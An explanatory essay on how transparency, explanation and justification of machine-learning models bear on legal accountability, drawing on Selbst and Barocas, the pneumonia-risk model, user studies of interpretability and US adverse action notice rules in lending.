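# Explainability and transparency of machine-learning models, and what each can support for legal accountability

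## Seeing how a model works and giving a reason for its output

Lawmakers, courts and researchers want machine-learning models to be transparent and explainable, especially when a model helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a welfare payment. Transparency means access to a model's inputs, its logic and how people use it, even if the person with access cannot understand them. An explanation is an account of how a model works, or why it gave a particular output, that a particular audience can understand. A person can have either one without the other, and a person with both may still not know whether the model's rules are lawful and defensible, which requires a separate justification. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018), a law review article mainly about private firms, examines the legal consequences of confusing transparency, explanation and justification.

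Definitions of these terms vary considerably. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton calls a model transparent if a person can in some sense understand its mechanism, so access to the model alone would not be enough. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute NIST's framework for managing AI risk, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made that decision. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC acknowledge in a 2025 specification on explainability that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined. The meaning of transparency given above is closest to the one in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence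 (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), where it means that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system.

### Four obstacles to understanding a model

Developers build a machine-learning model from examples with known outcomes. To predict loan repayment, for instance, a developer might collect records of 100,000 past loans that show which borrowers repaid. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions from the borrowers' details fit the recorded outcomes well, and the developer tests the model on loans outside the training set. The finished model takes a new applicant's details and returns a prediction. People chose the examples, the details to include and the outcome to predict, but nobody wrote the model's rules, as a programmer would in ordinary software.

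Selbst and Barocas, extending a classification by Jenna Burrell, sort critics' complaints about such models into four obstacles, the first of which is secrecy. People may not know that a scoring system exists, or may know that it exists but not how it works. Firms may keep a model secret because they fear that applicants who learn the rules will game them. They may also want to protect it as a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value and that its owner takes deliberate steps to keep from others. But a bank that lent money according to a manager's unwritten policy could be just as secretive, for the same reasons.

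The next obstacle is expertise. A regulator who obtains a model's source code still needs someone who can read it, and basic programming training may not be enough. This problem is not unique to algorithms either, since tax codes are hard to read without expertise.

A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that even experts with full access cannot follow them. Disclosing the rules therefore does not make the model understandable.

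People can understand the rules of a nonintuitive model, but those rules rest on statistical relationships that no one can explain with a sensible story. Selbst and Barocas distinguish "nonintuitive" from two similar terms. An "unintuitive" result surprises people but makes sense once explained, and a "counterintuitive" one is the opposite of what they expected. People cannot use intuition to make sense of a "nonintuitive" result at all. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. Critics often blame such rules on mere correlation and ask for causal rules instead. Selbst and Barocas doubt that this would help, because the real causes of a human action, such as mood, sleep and food, can be just as odd a mix.

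Selbst and Barocas hold that only inscrutability and nonintuitiveness set machine learning apart. Secrecy and the need for expertise can be problems in any kind of decision-making, and the same remedies apply, since a court can order disclosure and a litigant can hire an expert. Training procedures are valuable because they find subtle patterns that people overlook, but the same ability produces rules too intricate to follow or too strange to make sense of. Machine learning did not create these two problems, but it makes them much worse. Selbst and Barocas acknowledge that bureaucracies wrote convoluted rules long before computers, and people objected to arbitrary-looking criteria then too.

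### Running a model in one's head

Lipton proposed a strict test, called simulatability, of whether a person understands a model. The person should be able to use the input data and the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Selbst and Barocas adopt the test but allow for degrees. A person simulates the whole model if they can work out its output from any set of inputs, and part of it if they know only how certain inputs change the output. Selbst and Barocas treat this as a minimum and concede that it is a "remarkably flat and functional" idea of understanding, because a person can pass the test without knowing why the model behaves as it does.

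Four mathematical properties affect how hard the simulation is. One is linearity. In a linear model each input contributes in fixed proportion, so that the score has the form

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a fact about the applicant and each w is the weight that the model gives it. If an extra $100 of monthly income adds two points for a poor applicant, it adds two points for a rich one. Monotonicity is a weaker condition: more of the input always moves the score in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same amount. Continuity rules out jumps, so that a tiny change in the input cannot make a large change in the score.

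A real American credit-scoring system, which the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980 and Selbst and Barocas cite, had none of these properties. Applicants received 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 after six months, and 27 after a year and a half. They did not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years, so nobody could infer the scores in between from those for the shortest and longest stays.

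The remaining property is dimensionality, the number of variables. People can draw a relationship between two or three variables, but they cannot picture more than three dimensions. Where variables interact, the number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts can describe 1,024 different applicants, and thirty can describe more than a billion.

How easy a model is to follow depends on its size as well as its type. Linear models and decision trees (nested yes-or-no questions that end in a prediction) are generally considered clearer than neural networks, but Lipton pointed out that a linear model with enough variables, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Developers who want simulatability therefore have to limit a model's size, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* did by capping the depth of its decision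 trees.

### Four invented lenders

Suppose a lender publishes its scorecard. An applicant gets 25 points for having missed no payment in two years, 20 for an income above $3,000 a month, 15 for three years in the same job and 10 for debts below a third of income. The lender approves anyone with 50 points or more. An applicant who missed one payment in that period but meets the other three conditions scores 45, and can predict the refusal and identify the reason for it from the scorecard. Because the model is so small, making it transparent also explains its decision.

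A second lender also publishes everything, but its model is an ensemble of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies ten questions to the applicant and produces a vote for or against, and the majority decides. To check a single refusal by hand, the applicant would have to work through 5,000 questions, which would take about seven hours at five seconds each. The result would be a tally of, say, 231 votes for and 269 against, which doesn't explain the refusal even though the model is completely transparent. Understanding the model as a whole would mean examining up to 512,000 end points.

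This lender could use a separate method to explain an output afterwards, often by fitting a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one. Such a post hoc explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not correctly report what caused the output. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) warn in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that a simplified model can be reliable for cases similar to the one being explained and still mislead anyone who takes it as an account of the whole model.

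A third lender uses the small scorecard but keeps it secret, and sends the applicant with 45 points a letter giving "recent missed payment" as the reason. The letter is a true explanation, even though the model is not transparent. The applicant can check the payment record, but not whether the software added up the points correctly, whether the pass mark was really 50, or whether the card has another line for ZIP codes.

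The last lender publishes a one-line rule to refuse anyone who applies through the web browser that came with the computer. The rule is invented, but Selbst and Barocas discuss a similar real finding, taken from the legal scholar Pauline Kim, that employees who had installed a different browser stayed longer in their jobs. The lending rule is fully transparent. Anyone can apply it in their head, and the lender can state the reason for every refusal accurately in one sentence. But neither the rule nor the reason explains why a browser should have any bearing on repaying a loan. Even if browser choice predicts repayment in the lender's records, the pattern could be an accident of those records or a stand-in for something else, such as age.

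### Outcomes, logic and justification

The letter about the missed payment is what Selbst and Barocas call an outcome-based explanation. It states the facts that mattered to one decision, but not the rules that made them matter. The published scorecard is a logic-based explanation, which describes some or all of the rules a system uses to decide. American credit law relies on outcome-based explanations, in the adverse action notices that lenders must send when they refuse credit. European data protection law gives people a right to information about the logic involved. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

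The boundary between the two kinds is blurred. If the rules are simple enough to simulate, someone who has them and their own data can work out the outcome. But nobody can reconstruct a scorecard from the reason "recent missed payment" alone.

Both kinds of explanation describe a system, but a justification has to show that its rules are lawful and defensible. To show this, the browser lender would need material from outside the rule: evidence that the pattern holds for new applicants, figures on whom the rule excludes, and perhaps a record of the other rules it considered and dropped. Selbst and Barocas found that neither the disclosure laws nor the technical methods they surveyed went beyond describing how a model operates. In their view, people usually rely on intuition to judge a model from such a description, and intuition is little help with a rule like this one.

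### What legal accountability asks

Legal accountability means that a person or organisation has to answer for a decision before someone with the power to correct it, such as a court or a regulator. What people want to know depends on where they stand. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that the builder of a system may ask whether it works as intended, while the subject of a decision may ask whether the treatment was fair and what to do differently next time. For the law, five questions cover most of the ground:

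- Were the input data right?
- Did the system apply its rule correctly?
- Is the rule lawful?
- Can the person contest or change the result?
- Who answers for it?

Mistakes in the data and mistakes in applying the rule are both matters of fact, but detecting them takes different evidence. If the lender's file wrongly shows a missed payment, an applicant who learns that this was the reason for the refusal can spot the error without seeing the scorecard. If the software adds up the points wrongly, only someone with both the scorecard and the inputs can check the total.

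Whether a rule is lawful depends on the branch of law. The two main theories in American discrimination law are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, as when a lender treats an applicant worse because of race or sex. Disparate impact is liability for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks sufficient justification. A business reason may not be enough if an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative exists. The browser rule mentions no protected group, but if older applicants more often keep the browser that came with their computer, the lender will refuse them more often. Detecting this requires data on applicants as a group, because nobody could tell it from the published rule or from one refusal.

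The scope of disparate impact claims in lending is now disputed. In 2018 Selbst and Barocas thought such claims very likely available under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed them from its regulation under that act, effective 21 July 2026. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The claims remain available under federal housing law, which covers many home mortgages, and under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). For an unsecured loan like those of the four lenders, whether such a claim is available may therefore depend on the state.

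Public bodies in the United States must also provide due process, the constitutional guarantee that government will not take away a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure, which usually includes notice of the grounds and a chance to answer them. Selbst and Barocas exclude due process from their analysis because they were writing about the private sector.

To change a result, the applicant needs to know what to do before applying again. The letter about the missed payment helps somewhat, since the payment will drop out of the two-year window. The browser rule helps more, since anyone can install another browser in a few minutes, though the rule will probably stop predicting anything once enough applicants do so. To contest the result instead, the applicant needs grounds for saying that the decision was wrong and someone with the authority to reverse it.

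A lender may have bought its model from a vendor that trained it on a third company's data, and each company may blame the others or the machine for a decision. Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that the machine is no excuse, because no system is wholly inscrutable. The people who built or deployed it had a purpose, made choices and judged it fit for use, and outsiders can examine all of this, along with the system's inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll attributes opacity to the power that a system's controllers hold over the people it affects, and regards the use of inadequate technology as malpractice by the controller. This argument does not depend on anyone being able to follow 500 trees by hand. Even if a lender cannot trace how its model arrived at a refusal, outsiders can still ask why it chose that model, how it tested it and who approved its use.

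## The pneumonia model and Selbst and Barocas's argument about intuition

### A rule that asthma protects patients

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler linear method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers nevertheless decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients, and chose logistic regression.

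Their reason was a rule from another model the project had tested, which produced readable if-then rules. The rule assigned a lower risk of dying to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the rule looked medically wrong, and it perplexed the researchers at first, according to Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's account in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*. But it described the data accurately. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who survived only because of intensive care.

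The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, because they were trained on the same data. That alone would not have ruled the networks out, since the researchers could have corrected it, such as by removing asthma from the data. They worried more about patterns they did not know of. If pregnant patients also received aggressive treatment, for example, a neural network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home without anyone noticing the error.

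Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model meant to be both accurate and readable. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. There were 46 facts about each patient, such as age, temperature, blood test results and x-ray findings, but none about the treatment the patient went on to receive. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. It has the form

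score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + terms for ten pairs of facts

where b is a baseline and each x is a fact about the patient. In a linear model every f would be a straight line. Here each f can be any curve, and a doctor can look at it as a graph. The terms for pairs, such as age and cancer together, appear as coloured maps.

The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the total score into a probability of death. The baseline score is about −2.2, a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 to the score, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. A patient with both, and average in every other respect, therefore has a score of about −0.85 or higher and a risk of about 30% or more.

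The asthma rule appeared again among the 56 graphs and maps. The researchers could repair it by setting the asthma term to zero, or by redrawing its graph so that asthma raised the risk, without changing the rest of the model. They also found that the model assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern that researchers on the 1990s project had missed. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate further before changing anything.

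The graph for asthma did not show why the risk was lower. To work that out, the researchers had to know how hospitals treat asthmatic patients. They also had to consider what the model was for. The same rule would have been harmless, and even useful, in a model that forecast how many patients would survive under the usual care. The rule was dangerous in this model because the hospital would have used the model to decide who received that care.

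### If the rule had been about skin cancer

Selbst and Barocas imagine that the model had linked the risk of death to skin cancer instead of asthma. Asthma and pneumonia are obviously connected because both affect breathing, so an expert can tell that the model has the relationship backwards. The expert has no firm expectation about skin cancer to check the rule against. No obvious medical explanation supports the link, but it would be a mistake to dismiss it as an accident of the data.

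A doctor could probably think of a reason. For instance, drugs that suppress the immune system make both skin cancer and infections more likely. But the graph would look the same whether or not this was the reason, so inspecting it further would not tell us.

The real pneumonia model has a puzzle of this kind, in that the risk jumps slightly at ages 67 and 86. For the jump at 67, Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement, which may change how active people are, what health insurance they have and how soon they see a doctor. They find the jump at 86 harder to explain. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artefact of the model. To find out, they propose training the model on another sample of patients and checking whether the jump is still there.

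### From reading a rule to judging it

Selbst and Barocas use examples like these to argue that explanations contribute less to legal accountability than people expect. Their argument has five steps:

1. The law mostly wants justification. Discrimination law, for example, is concerned with whether the basis for a decision is acceptable, and an explanation matters mainly as a means of finding out.
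2. An explanation, whether outcome-based or logic-based, only describes. It does not show why the rules are what they are.
3. People get from the description to a verdict by intuition, usually without acknowledging it. They compare the rule with common sense or professional knowledge and decide whether it seems reasonable.
4. Intuition works for rules that are obviously good or obviously bad. It fails for strange rules, because people know nothing that would count for or against them.
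5. The value of machine learning lies largely in finding patterns that people would not have thought of. Intuition is therefore least reliable for the rules that make machine learning worth using.

Selbst and Barocas conclude that anyone who wants to know whether a model is justified has to ask why it has the rules it does, and look for the answer in records of how its developers built it.

A classifier of wolves and huskies shows how much intuition contributes to judging a model from an explanation. Using a post hoc method, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues found that a neural network told photographs of the two animals apart mostly by whether there was snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas point out that the reader has to supply three things for this explanation to discredit the model: the ability to recognise snow, the knowledge that snow is not part of a wolf, and a story about why the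 mistake occurred, namely that wolves live in snowier places.

While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas remembered the finding but disagreed about which animal had been photographed in snow, and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been equally convincing with the animals swapped. People's confidence in such a story is therefore poor evidence that it is true, although here the verdict on the classifier would have been correct either way.

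Most of the argument is sound, but the claim that machine learning is valuable largely because it finds strange patterns is doubtful, at least for the pneumonia data. The additive model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. When Caruana and colleagues replaced its continuous measurements with ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as ages 55 to 63, its AUC fell by about 0.01. Most of its lead therefore seems to have come from fitting familiar risk factors, such as age and temperature, more precisely. A lender that trains a model on browsing histories or shopping records is far more likely to find links that nobody can explain. How often intuition fails will therefore depend heavily on what data the developers use.

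### Dignity and better chances next time

Two other common reasons for wanting explanations do not depend on judging the rule. One is dignity. People feel powerless when they are subject to decisions they cannot understand, like the accused man in Franz Kafka's *The Trial*. Research by Tom Tyler and others shows that people care a great deal about being treated with respect and consistency, and may regard a proceeding as fair even if they lose.

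Selbst and Barocas accept that explanations have this inherent value, and say that they lack the space and expertise to do it justice. They object that dignity is hard to measure or to weigh against accuracy or fairness, and that it gives lawmakers little guidance on what kind of explanation to require. Tyler's findings also suggest a danger that a courteous explanation will make people more willing to put up with an unlawful rule.

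The other reason is to help people get a different result next time. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision. Someone denied a loan might learn, for instance, that an extra $200 of monthly income would have been enough for approval.

This is useful to an applicant who can earn another $200. But according to Selbst and Barocas, it helps people learn the rules without addressing whether the rules are fair, and it shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from a system's designers to the people the system affects. The smallest change that would alter the decision may also be one the applicant cannot make, unless the designers deliberately exclude such changes. Wachter and colleagues themselves concede that people who want to contest a decision will probably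 need to understand the logic behind it.

### Who should have to justify a strange rule

Several legal scholars draw a different conclusion from the failure of intuition. They argue that if no one can say why a rule works, the organisation using it should bear the consequences.

James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, whose 2016 article Selbst and Barocas discuss, imagine an employer whose model selects job applicants partly by their taste in music. Musical taste correlates with job performance, but also with membership in a protected group, and average performance differs between groups. The model may therefore be using musical taste as a stand-in for group membership. If the employer cannot explain why musical taste should matter to the job, Grimmelmann and Westreich would have the court presume that it is a stand-in, unless the employer proves otherwise. Pauline Kim similarly holds that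 a model with a disparate impact should be illegal if no one can give a sensible explanation of the relationship it relies on.

The case for this position is strong. The employer chose the variables, holds the data and can run further tests, while a rejected applicant usually has no access to any of it. Without the presumption, an employer could benefit from not knowing what its model measured, because a court would then be able to find out less. The presumption gives employers a reason to investigate strange patterns before using a model. It is also limited, because an employer whose rule harms no protected group would have nothing to prove. Kim adds that when a model is interpretable, people can at least discuss whether its criteria are acceptable. The Federal Reserve Board has similarly recommended that each feature in a lender's credit model have a "nexus" with creditworthiness, to avoid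 violating fair lending law.

Selbst and Barocas reply that this overlooks the possibility that a legitimate trait nobody has measured, such as patience, affects both people's taste in music and their job performance. The rule would then be strange but sound, and the presumption would treat it as discrimination. They also point out that discrimination law requires an employment test to have a manifest relationship to job performance, and that a statistically valid model can meet this requirement as a whole even if none of its features would individually.

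The study linking browser choice to job tenure shows the problem with relying on plausible stories. Kim thought that either some unobserved trait explained the link or it was "entirely coincidental". The chief analytics officer of the company involved said that people who install their own browser are informed consumers who make active choices. This may well be true, but the officer needed no further evidence to say it, and neither would an employer's lawyer. If a plausible story is enough to make a rule lawful, employers whose lawyers can think of one will rarely lose.

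The reply therefore defeats a test that depends on whether someone can tell a story to explain the rule, but it is a much weaker objection to placing the burden of proof on the employer. When a court cannot determine whether a rule is legitimate, one side has to lose, and the employer is far better placed to find out. The presumption seems reasonable as long as the employer can rebut it with evidence. For example, the employer could add more detailed information about applicants and check whether musical taste still improves the predictions, test the model on new applicants, or show that less discriminatory alternatives performed worse.

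The records that Selbst and Barocas want developers to keep would supply much of this evidence, and the burden of proof would give employers a reason to keep them. The two positions are compatible in this form. But the presumption would help only where the law still allows disparate impact claims, and whether it does is now uncertain for much American lending.

### Choosing a model that people can read

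A different response is to stop using models that people cannot follow. Kroll considers inscrutability a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", that developers make when they apply a learning method to data without first deciding what the result should capture. Kroll points out that aviation systems are also complex and still come with strong safety guarantees.

Kroll still does not favour explaining every output, because such explanations can become just-so stories that lend credibility to a false account, and they leave out effects on whole groups. Kroll puts more trust in careful testing, especially of whether a relationship is causal and would hold in the real world. For instance, the quality of borrowers' clothing might predict repayment, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could easily dress up to apply for a loan. Kroll would have developers reject a clothing-based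 model during evaluation. An experiment could test the worry about dressing up. The claim that clothes do not make people creditworthy is itself an intuition, though a very safe one.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 paper. She argued that developers should use interpretable models, which people can follow directly, for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards, since those explanations may not be faithful. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach cite Rudin's work among several studies in which simple models were nearly as accurate as complex ones, including on tasks in criminal justice and healthcare.

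The hospital results support Rudin on this point. On the pneumonia data, the additive model had an AUC of 0.857, higher than both of the less readable methods that Caruana and colleagues tried, random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). They also trained models on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days, and the additive model (0.783) and boosted trees (0.784) performed almost equally.

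Readable models still match more recent methods on some tasks. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared a readable model with boosted trees and tabular foundation models (large models trained in advance to handle tables of data) at identifying heart disease from American telephone surveys. Much of the accuracy that earlier studies had reported came from two survey answers that reflected a diagnosis the person had already received. Without those two answers, the readable model performed as well as the others. A model that relied on them would have been little use for screening, whether it was readable or complex, so the main fault lay in how researchers had evaluated their models.

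Lipton's warning about size applies to additive models too. The model for hospital returns used 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 terms. In their paper, its developers discussed the six most important terms for each of three patients instead of trying to present the whole model. Selbst and Barocas also say that a complex world may sometimes need a complex model. Even a very small model can be nonintuitive, as the browser rule is.

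Readable models also encourage people to correct whatever looks wrong to them. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), engineers used an additive model to predict lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake. Where part of a feature's curve contradicted established knowledge, they replaced the curve with a new one fitted to the part they trusted. They edited only influential features with a clear physical meaning, and left ground slope unedited because it had little effect on the predictions.

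This is a sensible way to use expertise in a field with well-tested physical laws. But the procedure would remove a real and surprising pattern as readily as an error. A lender that did the same would be writing its own beliefs about borrowers into the model, and some of those beliefs might be prejudices.

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations against both Rudin and the demand for complete accounts of a model. To assess a city council's decision to ban tall buildings, people usually need only the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, not scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli would apply the same standard to machines. An explanation can support a judgement if it is brief enough to understand and predicts what the system will do with other inputs, even if it simplifies what happens inside. Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending gives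 someone a high score because the person is Hispanic and has a sibling with a conviction for union picketing. Anyone who knows this can challenge the score without knowing anything about the rest of the model.

For Zerilli, such an explanation lets people with the relevant knowledge, such as the norms of sentencing or prudent lending, judge whether a decision is right. Where a correlation is baffling and existing knowledge doesn't help, Zerilli agrees with Selbst and Barocas that even a rich explanation may not be enough, and that it would be rash to dismiss the finding. They mainly disagree about how common these cases are. Zerilli treats them as exceptions, while Selbst and Barocas see them as the main attraction of machine learning.

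The pneumonia model gives Zerilli some support, since most of the graphs its developers discuss, such as those for breathing rate and fever, match what doctors already believed. But one medical model with well-understood inputs cannot show how often strange rules occur in hiring or credit.

### Whether people notice errors in models they can see

Selbst and Barocas assume that people will recognise an obviously bad rule. Researchers have tested this, with mixed results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. They published their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

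For the first experiment, they recruited 1,250 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to estimate the prices of flats in New York. Most participants had help from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some saw the weight the model gave each fact, and others saw a black box. A comparison group had no model. The researchers had adjusted the models to give the same predictions for nearly all the flats, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

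After ten practice flats, participants assessed twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two flats were unusual, and the model greatly overpriced them. The final flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so anyone who could see the weights could calculate that the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million.

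Participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model guessed its predictions best. They were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 and $239,000 for the black boxes. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, at $261,000. Seeing the weights therefore made a model easier to simulate only when it used two facts.

Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the flat with three bathrooms than those who could not. They were less likely to correct the mistake, even though the weights showed what caused it. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country, produced the same result.

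The later experiments suggest why. In the third, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, it returned when participants received no warning, but not when a message pointed out that the flat was unusual. The researchers think the extra detail overloaded people, so they didn't notice how unusual the flat was. This fits the pneumonia case, where researchers with medical knowledge were looking for problems and could take their time. The participants were members of the public, paid a fixed $2.50 in the first two experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how experts would perform.

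Recent studies have not produced a consistent picture either:

| Study | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) | Predicted demand for bicycles, with or without graphs of how the model worked | Average error of 108.75 with the graphs and 115.90 without, not a significant difference |
| *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) | Marked brief arousals in sleep recordings, with transparent or opaque assistance | Transparent assistance was 18% better on a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, but not significantly better for total counts |
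| *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) | Classified cases with a model that showed which features it had detected | Visible mistakes in the features made people less likely to follow correct predictions |

The sleep study gives the best evidence that transparency can help. The advantage was largest, at about 30%, when people used the assistance for quality control, which requires them to look for mistakes. This is consistent with the effect of the warning about unusual flats.

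The study of concept bottleneck models suggests a different problem, which is that people who spot a real flaw may draw the wrong conclusion about the decision. These models first detect features that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then base their prediction on them. Each visible mistake in the features multiplied the odds that a participant would follow a correct prediction by 0.72, so someone with an 80% chance of following it would have a 74% chance after one mistake. The effect did not appear when participants could correct the features themselves. This was an exploratory analysis with at most two mistakes per case, so the evidence is weak.

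Written reasons are no easier to check. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning from a language model, some of which contained errors. They found missing steps the hardest to notice. Participants who overlooked an error trusted the model about as much as those who had read sound reasoning. A lender's explanation that leaves out an important factor could be especially hard to challenge, because nothing in the text looks wrong.

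In most of these experiments, people could use general knowledge to recognise a mistake, such as predicting that a small flat has three bathrooms. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) uses a harder test, which is closer to the skin cancer example. The researchers trained a model on incomplete data, so it made systematic errors for certain values of its inputs. They showed participants graphs of how each input affected the prediction, and asked them to choose from six options the range where the model was badly wrong. General beliefs about the subject do not determine the right answer. The researchers identified it by comparing the model with a second one trained on the full data. An applicant or a court examining a lender's model would not normally have a second model like this.

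## A refused loan in the United States: reasons without rules

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before machine learning was common in credit. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and two years later extended it to race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds. The act introduced the adverse action notice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates the agencies that keep people's credit histories, such as Experian and TransUnion, later gained a similar requirement. Regulation B sets out how lenders must apply the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Federal Reserve Board wrote it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took charge of it in 2011.

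The notice is an outcome-based explanation, so a lender can keep its rules to itself.

### What a lender has to disclose

Adverse action covers more than refused loans. eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* defines it to also include refusing a request for a higher credit limit, and closing one customer's account or worsening its terms for reasons other than inactivity or missed payments. The definition excludes a counteroffer that the applicant accepts, so someone who asks for $10,000 and accepts $4,000 has no right under this act to learn why the lender didn't offer more.

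The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can include its reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Selbst and Barocas note that, under Regulation B, a lender cannot meet this requirement by saying that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score.

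The official commentary on the regulation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several rules that matter for scoring models:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The example in the commentary is "age of automobile".
- No fixed number of reasons applies, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
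- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The notice requirement therefore does not stop a lender from marking people down for driving an old car, even if applicants find the rule baffling. The lender has to disclose the rule but does not have to justify it.

The regulation's sample letters are in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, reproduced by CustomsMobile. The first has a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "no credit file", "length of employment" and "excessive obligations in relation to income", followed by a blank line for any other. Lenders do not have to use this letter, but using it properly counts as compliance. According to Selbst and Barocas, most lenders therefore pick reasons from the list.

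The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries (requests by lenders to see the applicant's credit report).

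One letter can therefore contain two lists of reasons. The key factors explain the score, which another company may have calculated, while the principal reasons explain the lender's decision. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender that gives the first list must still give the second. It also cannot state only that it consulted a credit report. If it refused the loan because the report showed overdue debts, it has to say so.

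An applicant's rights also depend on how the lender obtained a record, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out for rental histories. If the lender buys the history from a consumer reporting agency, the applicant can get a copy and dispute it. If it comes from another outside source, the sample letter offers only the right to ask in writing about the nature of the information. A late rent payment could lead to the same refusal in both cases, but the applicant would find it much easier to correct a mistake in the first.

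### Awareness, education and discrimination

Drawing partly on a 1976 Senate report, Selbst and Barocas say the notice is meant to alert people that a lender has acted against them, teach them how to get a better result, and prevent discrimination.

The notice achieves the first purpose almost by definition, apart from gaps such as the accepted counteroffer.

The requirement is less reliable as a way to educate applicants. Winnie Taylor, who studied it soon after it took effect, thought that reasons like "no credit file" and "unable to verify income" were self-explanatory and made it clear what to do. Reasons like "length of employment" were harder to use. An applicant given this reason may guess that they should stay in their job, but they won't know for how long, and they can't do anything about it right away.

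The notice is more useful for finding mistakes in the data. Suppose a lender gives "number of recent inquiries" as a reason for refusing someone who has applied for no other credit all year. That person has good reason to order their credit report, and may find that the agency has mixed up their file with someone else's. The notice therefore helps most with whether the input data were right, out of the five legal questions set out at the start.

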